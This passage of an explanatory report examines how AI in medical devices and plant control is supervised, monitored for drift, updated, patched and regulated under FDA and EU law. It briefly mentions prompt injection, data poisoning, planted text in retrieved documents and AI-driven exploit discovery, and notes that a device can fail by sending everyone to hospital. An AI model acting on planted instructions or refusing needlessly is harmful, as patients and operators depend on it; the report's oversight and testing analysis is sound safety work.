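Suppose the supervisor corrects 42 percent of errors, the share of harmful advice in Kenya that went no further. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, the supervisor reduces total errors as long as they spoil fewer than about 10 percent of its correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, that limit falls to about 2 percent. A better AI therefore needs a more careful supervisor, which supports Emanuel's argument.

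Errors also differ in severity. If an uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled output, the limit for the better AI rises from about 2 percent to about 22 percent. This favours having people concentrate on the few outputs that could do serious harm.

A supervisor's net effect also changes if an attack or a faulty update suddenly makes the AI wrong half the time. On an ordinary day, a supervisor who wrongly changes 5 percent of the AI's correct outputs adds a net of about 3 errors per 100 cases. During the failure, the same person would prevent a net of about 18 per 100, if they still correct 42 percent of the errors after months in which the AI was nearly always right.

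## What happens to safety when the model, the threats or the surroundings change?

An approval reflects a system as it was when someone tested it. The manufacturer may later update the model. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of radiology AI devices authorised by the FDA, 44.9 percent of which had since had software version updates. Even without an update, a system can become less safe if the patients or machines it deals with change, or if attackers learn new methods.

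### When the surroundings drift

Sometimes drift affects only the inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift. If a waterworks installs vibration sensors that read 10 percent higher than the old ones, a model that forecasts bearing failures will receive numbers it rarely saw in training. In concept drift, the same inputs come to predict different outcomes. If the waterworks switches to a tougher make of bearing, a vibration that used to precede a failure may now be harmless. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an admissions tool that a hospital tests on general patients and then uses to manage the queue for intensive care.

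The surest way to detect drift is to compare the model's forecasts with what happened, but a forecast of failure within 30 days takes up to 30 days to check. Some can never be checked. If a technician replaces a bearing because of an alert, nobody learns whether the old bearing would have failed.

In the meantime, owners can watch for indirect signs. *TRIAGE* recommends tracking the model's inputs, its confidence and the spread of risks it predicts, and revalidating it periodically on newly collected cases. One method that *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions is the CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of small departures from normal:

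new total = max(0, old total + today's value − normal value − allowance).

For example, the bearing model normally flags 2 pumps in 100 each day, and after the sensor change it flags 3. With an allowance of 0.5, the total grows by 0.5 a day and reaches an alarm level of 4 on the eighth day. The same chart could miss the switch to tougher bearings, because the readings and forecasts might look normal while fewer forecasts came true. The works would have to inspect the bearings it removes to catch that.

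Hospitals can check a sample in a similar way. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that AI would otherwise clear alone. If they read 50 a week and find nothing missed in six weeks, the rule of three puts the miss rate below 1 percent. This is slow, because an AI that cleared 1,000 X-rays a week and missed something in 1 percent of them would have missed something in about 60 patients by then.

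*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to rank patients by risk. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the share of all patients whom the algorithm correctly flagged fell from 1.8 percent at the 2016 baseline to 1.4 percent. If it flagged one patient in ten, the number of correct flags per 100 fell from about 18 to 14. Such a fall can partly reflect fewer patients having the outcome, even if the algorithm ranks them as well as before. Either way, a larger share of the follow-up work goes to patients who do not need it.

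Retraining can help. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which updating a model for acute kidney injury improved its performance. But someone has to notice the drift first, and *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* describes a lack of clear responsibility for doing so. Interviewees said that drift is a common problem in hospitals and that even new laboratory hardware can make a model's predictions fail.

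### When the supplier changes the model

A manufacturer that builds on a cloud-based foundation model may not control when that model changes. A new version might read the tables in a pump manual better but give unsupported answers more often when the manual doesn't cover a question. The manufacturer's test results would still be from the old version. Better benchmark scores from the supplier would not be enough, because the FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains.

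Version pinning keeps a product on one named version of the model until the manufacturer has tested and approved the next. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate pinning and advance notice of changes with their suppliers. The contract needs to cover more than the model's weights, because a supplier could also alter the output by changing its filters or hidden instructions.

Pinning also ends when the supplier retires the version. The manufacturer then has to withdraw the feature or move to another model, perhaps before it has finished testing the replacement. Running downloaded weights inside the device avoids this, but the model gets no better at resisting new attacks, and small open models have the worst record against prompt injection.

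Repeat testing can catch unannounced changes. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly test would be enough to detect a cloud supplier changing its model without notice. Whether it is enough depends on the size of the change. If a model normally gets 2 percent of answers wrong, a test of 300 fresh cases should produce about 6 errors. An alarm set at 12 errors would go off falsely about once in 50 nights. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would catch it on the first night about half the time. But if a dangerous error went from one case in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the test would find one only about every third night, and it would not stand out among the ordinary errors.

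In its August discussion paper, the FDA asked the whole industry about supplier changes. It also proposed a voluntary file in which model suppliers could give the agency confidential information, including commitments to announce updates. The FDA acknowledged that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information, so a manufacturer is safer relying on its own contract with the supplier.

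### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get permission for specific changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the plan three parts: a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks.

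| Proposed change | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy | Yes, if the result meets criteria set in advance |
| Accepting the same signal from a new source | Yes |
| Adapting the device to a subgroup of the approved patients | Yes, after retraining on more data from that subgroup |
| Updating the model automatically | Possibly, and clear limits on the updates help the FDA's review |
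| Giving the device a new intended use | No |
| Making unspecified improvements | No, because nobody can test them against a plan |

The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical imaging device that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer retrains the model, making it 20 percent faster with statistically equivalent accuracy. The plan covers this change, so the manufacturer only has to document it. Using the device with a different dose of the imaging drug would require a new submission, because the plan does not include that change.

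The assessment has to compare each modified version with the original device, because small losses could otherwise add up. If each update were allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the version before, ten updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 95 to 85 percent.

For example, Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, was updated under its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. The developers also made sure that no patient's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version performed no worse than the previous one for any subgroup.

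Most AI devices are authorised without a plan. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent) had one. Innolitics found that 12 of the 86 authorised in the second quarter of 2026 (14 percent) had plans. Plans are optional, and the ordinary route can be quick. In the second quarter of 2026, the median time to a decision was 29 days for a Special 510(k), a shorter route for some changes to a manufacturer's own device, and 170.5 days for a traditional 510(k).

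A PCCP is a poor fit for changes that a supplier makes without warning, because the manufacturer must describe and test a change before patients receive it. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the FDA is considering PCCPs as one way to handle some changes to generative devices. A PCCP would work for a supplier's update only if the manufacturer could keep using the old version while it tested the new one. The plan would also have to list the replacement, which UpDoc's does not.

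### Old equipment and fast attackers

Industrial and medical equipment often stays in use for ten to thirty years, while attack methods can change within months. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, writes in the trade magazine POWER that AI can now find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to detect an incident and recover. He gives no source for the 15-minute figure, which is close to the 16 minutes Booz Allen reported for its fastest laboratory attack.

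Faster attackers can invalidate a safety argument even if the equipment has not changed. The owner of the tank with a working float switch could tolerate a model that failed against one attack in 3,000, assuming 300 attempts a year. If automated tools raise the number of attempts to 30,000 a year, the tolerable rate falls to one in 300,000.

Defenders can use AI to find flaws too, but someone then has to write and install a patch for each one. Simonovich expects suppliers to concentrate on current products and stop supporting older versions. A plant could then have 15-year-old controllers with easily found flaws that nobody will fix.

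Even when a patch exists, installing it on a running plant can require stopping the equipment. The owner first has to check that the patch works with the plant's programs, then wait for a planned shutdown, which may be a year away. If the patch changes safety software, IEC 61508 also requires engineers to analyse its impact and repeat the affected tests. A medical device manufacturer has to test the patch on every version it supports, and hospitals have to find time to take each device out of use.

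Medical regulation causes less of this delay than people might assume. According to the FDA's guidance, a patch that only closes a security hole, without significantly affecting safety or effectiveness, generally needs no new submission. The manufacturer documents the patch under its own quality system, but still has to establish that it has no such effect.

While they wait, owners can make the flaw harder to reach. Simonovich recommends using firewalls, dividing the network into zones, and letting only approved programs run. He also advises keeping copies of known-safe settings so that staff can restore them after an attack. In a plant with AI, the owner can also withdraw the model's permission to change anything, or return to conventional control until the patch is ready.

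### Patch now or test first?

A fast update closes a security hole but may invalidate the evidence that the system is safe. Whether to update quickly or wait depends on how the risk of leaving the hole open compares with the risk of running the updated system without valid safety evidence.

Suppose a pump's network software has a flaw, and each week without a patch brings a 0.1 percent chance of an attack that causes a spill. Full testing takes 12 weeks, so waiting carries a risk of about 1.2 percent. If an untested patch has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a spill through some new fault, the owner should install it at once. But if a firewall would stop nine attacks in ten, waiting carries a risk of only 0.12 percent, and the owner should test first. These figures are invented, and a real owner would have to guess at most of them, but they show that isolating equipment makes it safer to wait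 for testing. An insulin pump that has to communicate with a phone is harder to isolate, so its maker may have to release a patch after testing only the functions that could hurt someone.

Updating a few units first limits the damage from a bad patch, but the others stay exposed for longer. Restoring the old version also brings back the vulnerability the patch fixed.

Good design can avoid much of this dilemma. If the float switch has no connection to the network software, the owner can replace that software overnight and the 1,500 successful trials of the switch will still be valid evidence. But when a single program handles both the network and the shutdown, any patch calls all of its evidence into question.

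The side effects of a security fix are hardest to limit when the fix changes the model itself. Retraining a model to resist a new form of prompt injection changes its weights, which can also change its answers to questions unrelated to security. Engineers can often block the same attack by narrowing a permission or adding a range check, and they can test that small change separately. If only retraining will help, the manufacturer should treat the retrained model as a new model and repeat the safety tests.

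### What an investigator needs

Running a generative model again may not reproduce a fault, so the device has to record the model's output and everything that could have influenced it.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose details that every AI incident report should include. The table lists these details, adapted to a device with a generative model, and adds the settings, retrieved documents and safeguards.

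| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model, its instructions and its settings, including randomness | Whether an update came before the fault |
| The full input, including sensor readings and retrieved documents | Whether the model received false data or planted text |
| The exact output, with any stated uncertainty | What the model contributed |
| Any change made by a filter or limit | Whether a safeguard worked |
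| The user's response and the action that followed | Whether anyone questioned the output |
| The number of times people used the system | How often such faults occur |

With these records, an investigator can run the same input 100 times. If the dangerous answer appears in three runs, the model can produce it without any hardware fault. The test requires the same version of the model, so a manufacturer should ask the supplier to keep retired versions available for investigations.

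Text takes up little space. An agent that reads 80 kilobytes every five minutes produces about 23 megabytes a day, while a camera that takes ten 100-kilobyte images a second produces 86 gigabytes. A small device could keep only the last hour of images and save them permanently when an alarm sounds, but it would lose evidence of any fault that people noticed later. Medical logs also contain private information, which is a reason to limit who can read them and how long the manufacturer keeps them.

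### How often do reports identify AI as the cause?

Existing reports can't provide a reliable figure. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) for 36 devices, or 5.2 percent of the devices it studied. The events involved products that contain AI, but the cause may have been a cable, a user or ordinary software.

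Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. More than 98 percent concerned fewer than five devices, perhaps because the makers of those devices report more diligently. No report gave the location of the event, and 73 percent did not state whether a health professional had made the report. Two reports were classified as deaths, but the details in both indicated that the device was not to blame. One reported injury followed a false negative that the manufacturer traced to a human analyst. Ren and colleagues note that the problem code for software covers both ordinary programs and AI, so it does not distinguish AI faults from other software faults.

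Some AI failures are never reported because no single case reveals them. If a model gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be working correctly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the model is badly wrong. Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA's system has no way to report drift, because it collects individual events.

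This matters because the FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty about generative devices before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies to obtain FDA clearance, supports the idea because a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients. That criticism is fair, but this approach protects patients only if the monitoring can detect a slow loss of accuracy, which incident reports cannot do at present. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also report every three months on a device's performance and on any significant change in its training data or conditions of use.

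## What do regulators and security agencies require?

The quarterly reports are only a proposal by Babic and colleagues. What a manufacturer or plant owner must do now depends on the legal force of each document. Breaking a binding law can bring penalties. Approval practice is what a regulator expects to see before it allows a product on the market, but a company may propose another way to satisfy the same law. Ignoring voluntary advice brings no penalty, although a court could later use the advice to judge whether an owner took reasonable care.

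| Document | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US section 524B, on medical device cybersecurity | Binding | Applies since March 2023 |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Approval practice | Updated February 2026 |
| FDA guidance on the life cycle of AI devices | Approval practice | Draft published January 2025; not binding in draft or final form |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | None | Comments closed 19 October 2026 |
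| US grid security standards | Binding | Apply to the high-voltage network |
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Voluntary advice | Published December 2025 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Applies since May 2021 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding | Start December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding | Applies from 20 January 2027; a 2006 directive applies until then |
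| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |

### Security duties for US medical devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features an attacker could exploit. A company that applies to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must have processes that keep the device and related systems secure. It must also issue patches, and must patch critical flaws as soon as possible. Finally, it must supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

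These duties suit ordinary software better than models. A patch can close a flaw in serving software such as Triton, but it can't remove an LLM's weakness to prompt injection. A bill of materials that lists a foundation model's name and version doesn't show whether the training data was poisoned. The duties begin only when a maker applies to the FDA, so they don't cover an infusion pump cleared 15 years ago until its maker submits a change.

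The FDA explains in its cybersecurity guidance how manufacturers can meet the law. It updated the guidance in February 2026 to match its new quality management rules. It recommends that manufacturers model likely attacks, test the device against them, and show how data moves between the device, the cloud and the hospital. They may use other methods but would have to justify them to FDA reviewers.

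The FDA's draft life-cycle guidance deals with AI directly, from the choice of training data to monitoring in use, and covers attacks such as data poisoning. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the American Medical Association urged the FDA to finalise it. Another group objected that the draft encouraged monitoring after sale without requiring it. A final version could not require it either, because FDA guidance only makes recommendations.

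Some health software does not need FDA review. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) describes guidance from January 2026 on when software that supports clinicians' decisions falls outside the legal definition of a device. Separate guidance covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. A single marketing claim can be enough to change a product's regulatory status. An app that comments on glucose "for wellness" could therefore face very different rules from one that recommends a dose, even if both run the same model.

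### Placing an insulin app on the FDA's two axes

The FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has less force than guidance. The agency published it to collect early views, proposed no policy, and left open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers.

The independence axis has four stages, according to Innolitics: software may give information without directing an action, give information that directs an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis runs from limited to severe harm. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high even though the software only provides information. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that orders clot-dissolving treatment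 for a stroke.

UpDoc's app tells a patient how many units of insulin to inject, so it directs an action without taking it. A wrong dose can cause severe low blood sugar, so the app sits near the top of the severity axis. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not change the app's placement, because the FDA would judge the substance of the message. If a pump delivered the same dose without asking, the product would move to the last stage of independence, but a wrong dose would be just as harmful.

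Classification is harder if a language model only records the patient's readings and a fixed rule sets the dose. A manufacturer that assessed only the conversation could put the model in the lowest risk category, because recording a number doesn't tell anyone what to do. But recording 118 as 180 can raise the dose, so a manufacturer that also considered the effect on the injected dose would put the model near the highest category.

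The FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop. A chat that begins with general facts about insulin may end with an instruction to take more of it.

### A licensing exam for software

The FDA's competency assessment is meant for generative devices, whose possible inputs, like the patients a doctor might meet, are too numerous to test in full. It would start with large numbers of tests without patients, run on the finished device and not just on the foundation model. The manufacturer would choose from ten elements according to the device's use and risk.

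Three elements concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose even under prompt injection, and expressing uncertainty. Four cover clinical skill, including arithmetic and clear communication. Two cover consistency across repeated runs and performance across groups of patients. The last covers agents. A device could fail by being too cautious, for example by sending everyone to hospital.

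For an insulin app, the tests would include implausible values and different accents. These tests nearly cover the "one eighteen" error but might still miss it, because 180 is a plausible reading. The result would also depend on the pass mark. Covington notes that the FDA has not described how much scrutiny it would apply in each region of the two-axis grid.

The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five methods, in rising order of rigour:

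- running the device on past patients' data
- shadow deployment, in which the device works in a live clinic but its output does not affect care
- conversations with trained actors
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a study that follows new patients

Not every device would need the last of these. Shadow deployment could show how often an app misrecognizes real patients' speech without endangering them, but not whether patients would follow incorrect dosing advice.

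An LLM could grade the answers if it were independent of both the device's manufacturer and the model's developer. That would make large tests cheaper, but the grader and the model being tested could still make the same mistake.

The voluntary master file for foundation models would include the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare and the safeguards around the model. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The device maker would still have to demonstrate safety, perhaps by citing the confidential file, which it could not read.

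The FDA asks whether agents need extra checks because they act in multiple steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. Its proposed tests cover whether an agent plans within safe limits, detects tool failures, and stops for human review before an irreversible action. The FDA does not propose a separate regulatory regime for agents, and some agents used in healthcare may not be medical devices.

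Covington also finds it unclear how the two axes relate to the existing risk classes for medical devices (I, II and III). The FDA may take years to clarify this. It published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only later. In the meantime, companies have to infer the FDA's expectations from individual decisions such as UpDoc's clearance.

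### What the commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*) from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes how provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The argument is sound for faults that only the developer can fix, but it also suits providers, who would otherwise carry more of the blame.

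The most detailed industry position is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber represents device manufacturers and foundation-model suppliers, among others. It supports using the two axes to guide how much evidence a device needs, but opposes using them as a new classification system. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, since manufacturers might otherwise describe similar devices differently. A model that only records glucose readings could be placed in two ways, which supports that request.

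The Chamber warns that if a small difference in placement brought much heavier duties, companies would design products to avoid those duties rather than to reduce risk. The Chamber also proposes replacing broad claims of "competency" with tests of particular tasks. This is a sensible proposal, because a high score for medical knowledge would not show that an app recognizes spoken numbers correctly.

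The Chamber objects to treating every patient-facing device as riskier. That objection would make little difference to an insulin app, because the Chamber itself distinguishes information to discuss at a future appointment from a recommendation to change medication immediately.

The FDA also asked about its idea of relying more on monitoring after sale, a shift its device centre has been reluctant to make in practice, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*.

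### Power and water: mostly advice

The joint guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners is voluntary. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The May 2026 guidance on AI agents is also voluntary.

The agencies' firmest judgement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can hallucinate. Having a person approve an LLM's recommendations would formally follow this advice, but the LLM would still in effect make the decision if, for example, a grid operator in a hurry accepted a switching recommendation without checking it.

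The agencies hold people ultimately responsible for functional safety. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Where AI updates the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to prompt a person to step in. Staff should be able to check the AI's output independently, for example with a separate temperature sensor. Logs should record the AI under its own identity so investigators can distinguish its commands from an operator's.

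The advice on vendors is more concrete. Owners should negotiate contracts that require the vendor to explain which AI features a product contains and where the model runs. The vendor should also warn them if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Owners should control how the vendor uses plant data and when AI features are on, and should ask whether the product can work without constant internet access.

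Such terms would help the owners in the SANS survey who did not know whether their AI could write to the control system, but a small water company may lack the bargaining power to get them.

Binding rules depend on the sector. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes security standards for the high-voltage grid, which become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. Owners must control access, manage changes to important systems, assess suppliers and report incidents, and regulators can fine those who do not. The standards apply whether or not a system uses AI, and the main test for whether they cover a piece of equipment is whether its failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes.

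Water systems and most local distribution lines fall outside these standards. US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to electronic systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. It does not set a comparable national list of security controls for water systems.

### How EU law divides one product

In the European Union, several laws can apply to the same product. The Medical Device Regulation covers the safety and performance of medical devices, including their software. The Machinery Regulation covers the physical safety of machines. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of most products that contain software and can connect to a network or another device. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, logging, human oversight and resistance to attack.

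Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an outside body to assess the product. The Act also lists particular uses as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The EU postponed these duties through an amending regulation that, Cooley reports, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to COBALT, the EU delayed them because technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines were not ready. The delay means companies don't have to comply before anyone has defined how, but it also allows products to be sold for longer without the extra checks.

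Other parts of the Act were not delayed. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists two new bans from 2 December 2026, one on AI that generates intimate images without consent and one on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The amendments also give the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

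Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required suppliers releasing new general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, such as device makers, with an exemption for some open models. In the US, a supplier's submission of a master file to the FDA would be voluntary, and the device maker might never see its contents.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. These duties also cover products already on sale.

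OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. The Act would not have covered that case, because the flaw was in someone else's system. But a manufacturer that took 29 days to report an exploited flaw in its own product would miss the Act's first deadline by four weeks.

### An insulin adviser

In the United States, an app that tells patients how much insulin to take needs FDA review and must meet section 524B. The foundation model's supplier does not need FDA authorisation unless it sells a medical device itself, so the app's maker has to get notice of model changes through a contract.

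In the EU, an outside body would have to assess the app under the Medical Device Regulation, because wrong advice could seriously harm a patient. That requirement would also make the app high-risk under the AI Act, but the duties for such high-risk systems don't start until August 2028.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so it could apply to a smart speaker that sends a patient's voice to an insulin app, but not to the app itself. If attackers exploited a flaw in the speaker, its manufacturer would have 24 hours to send an early warning. The app's maker would have to report serious incidents under the medical device rules, usually within 15 days. The speaker's manufacturer might therefore have to report an exploited flaw that had not yet endangered a patient, while the app's maker might not.

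### A control-room assistant

An AI assistant that recommends switching operations on the high-voltage grid is harder to classify because it does not operate any equipment. Once an operator followed it, a wrong recommendation could easily harm the grid within the 15-minute limit in the US standards. The owner could argue that the operator caused the harm and that the assistant only provided information. If the owner is right, the strictest controls that apply to the switch would not apply to the assistant.

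The same uncertainty arises in Europe. Under the AI Act, a part counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, which could describe this assistant. But a supplier may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. The supplier must document that conclusion. The Cyber Resilience Act might not apply either if the supplier offers the assistant only as a cloud service. EU security law would still require the grid company to manage its own cyber risks and report significant incidents.

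Thapa and colleagues' grid scenario falls into this gap, because the assistant only advises and a person approves the action.

### A household robot

In the United States, a robot that uses a language model to plan chores and a conventional program to avoid collisions does not need any agency's approval before sale. The manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. Regulators are therefore likely to hear of a dangerous plan only after the robot is in people's homes.

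In the EU, the robot would have to meet security rules under the Cyber Resilience Act, but different laws could cover its physical safety. The Machinery Regulation excludes domestic appliances covered by the EU's electrical or radio equipment rules. A robot vacuum is clearly a domestic appliance, but it is less clear whether a robot with arms that cooks and lifts people out of bed counts as one.

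If the robot counts as a machine, the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of certain self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. The collision program does not use machine learning, and the language model does not perform a safety function. The manufacturer might therefore assess both systems itself, and the language model would not be high-risk under the AI Act. The language model could still cause the robot to leave a pan on a hot stove, and the collision program would not prevent that.

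The 2026 amendments also create uncertainty about machinery. COBALT lists it among the products whose AI Act duties start in August 2028, while SRD Rechtsanwälte treats it as a special case.

The Cyber Resilience Act would not normally require a manufacturer to report an accident that involved no attacker. If the forgotten pan started a fire and injured someone, the manufacturer would have to report it under general consumer safety law.

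### Are more rules needed?

Device companies argue that existing rules cover most of these risks. When the FDA earlier asked for views on monitoring, AdvaMed, their trade association, and others said current controls after sale were sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Manufacturers already have to investigate complaints, correct faults and control changes. A second set of reports on the same faults would add cost without necessarily finding anything new.

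New rules can also delay useful products. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association notes that over 96 percent of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. The association argues that this route limits how many uses a company can seek approval for at one time, which may slow adoption and raise costs. The trial of voice-based insulin dosing suggested that delay can harm patients as well as companies.

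The case for more rules starts with problems that existing controls miss, such as drift. MedTech Dive reports that patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, while medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for that reporting. Voluntary measures are also weakest where companies have little reason to cooperate, which the FDA says is true of foundation model suppliers.

The FDA has begun to collect some of the missing evidence without imposing new duties on manufacturers. On 3 December, the non-profit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to analyse 12 months of data on how AI devices perform in US hospitals and to publish the results. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027. Hospitals that already monitor their AI well may be the most willing to join, so the results could overstate how well the devices perform nationally.

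Congress may also change the rules. Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would divide oversight of AI health products between the FDA and the federal health IT office, and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. The comment period ran until 1 December, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Rolling review could get security fixes and better models to patients sooner. If a supplier changes its product without notice, rolling review would help only if the device maker learned of the change in time to submit it.

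The industry's objection is strongest against duties that repeat work manufacturers already do, and much weaker against requiring model suppliers to announce changes in advance. Such notice would cost a supplier far less than a clinical study, and device makers can't reliably get the same information by testing.
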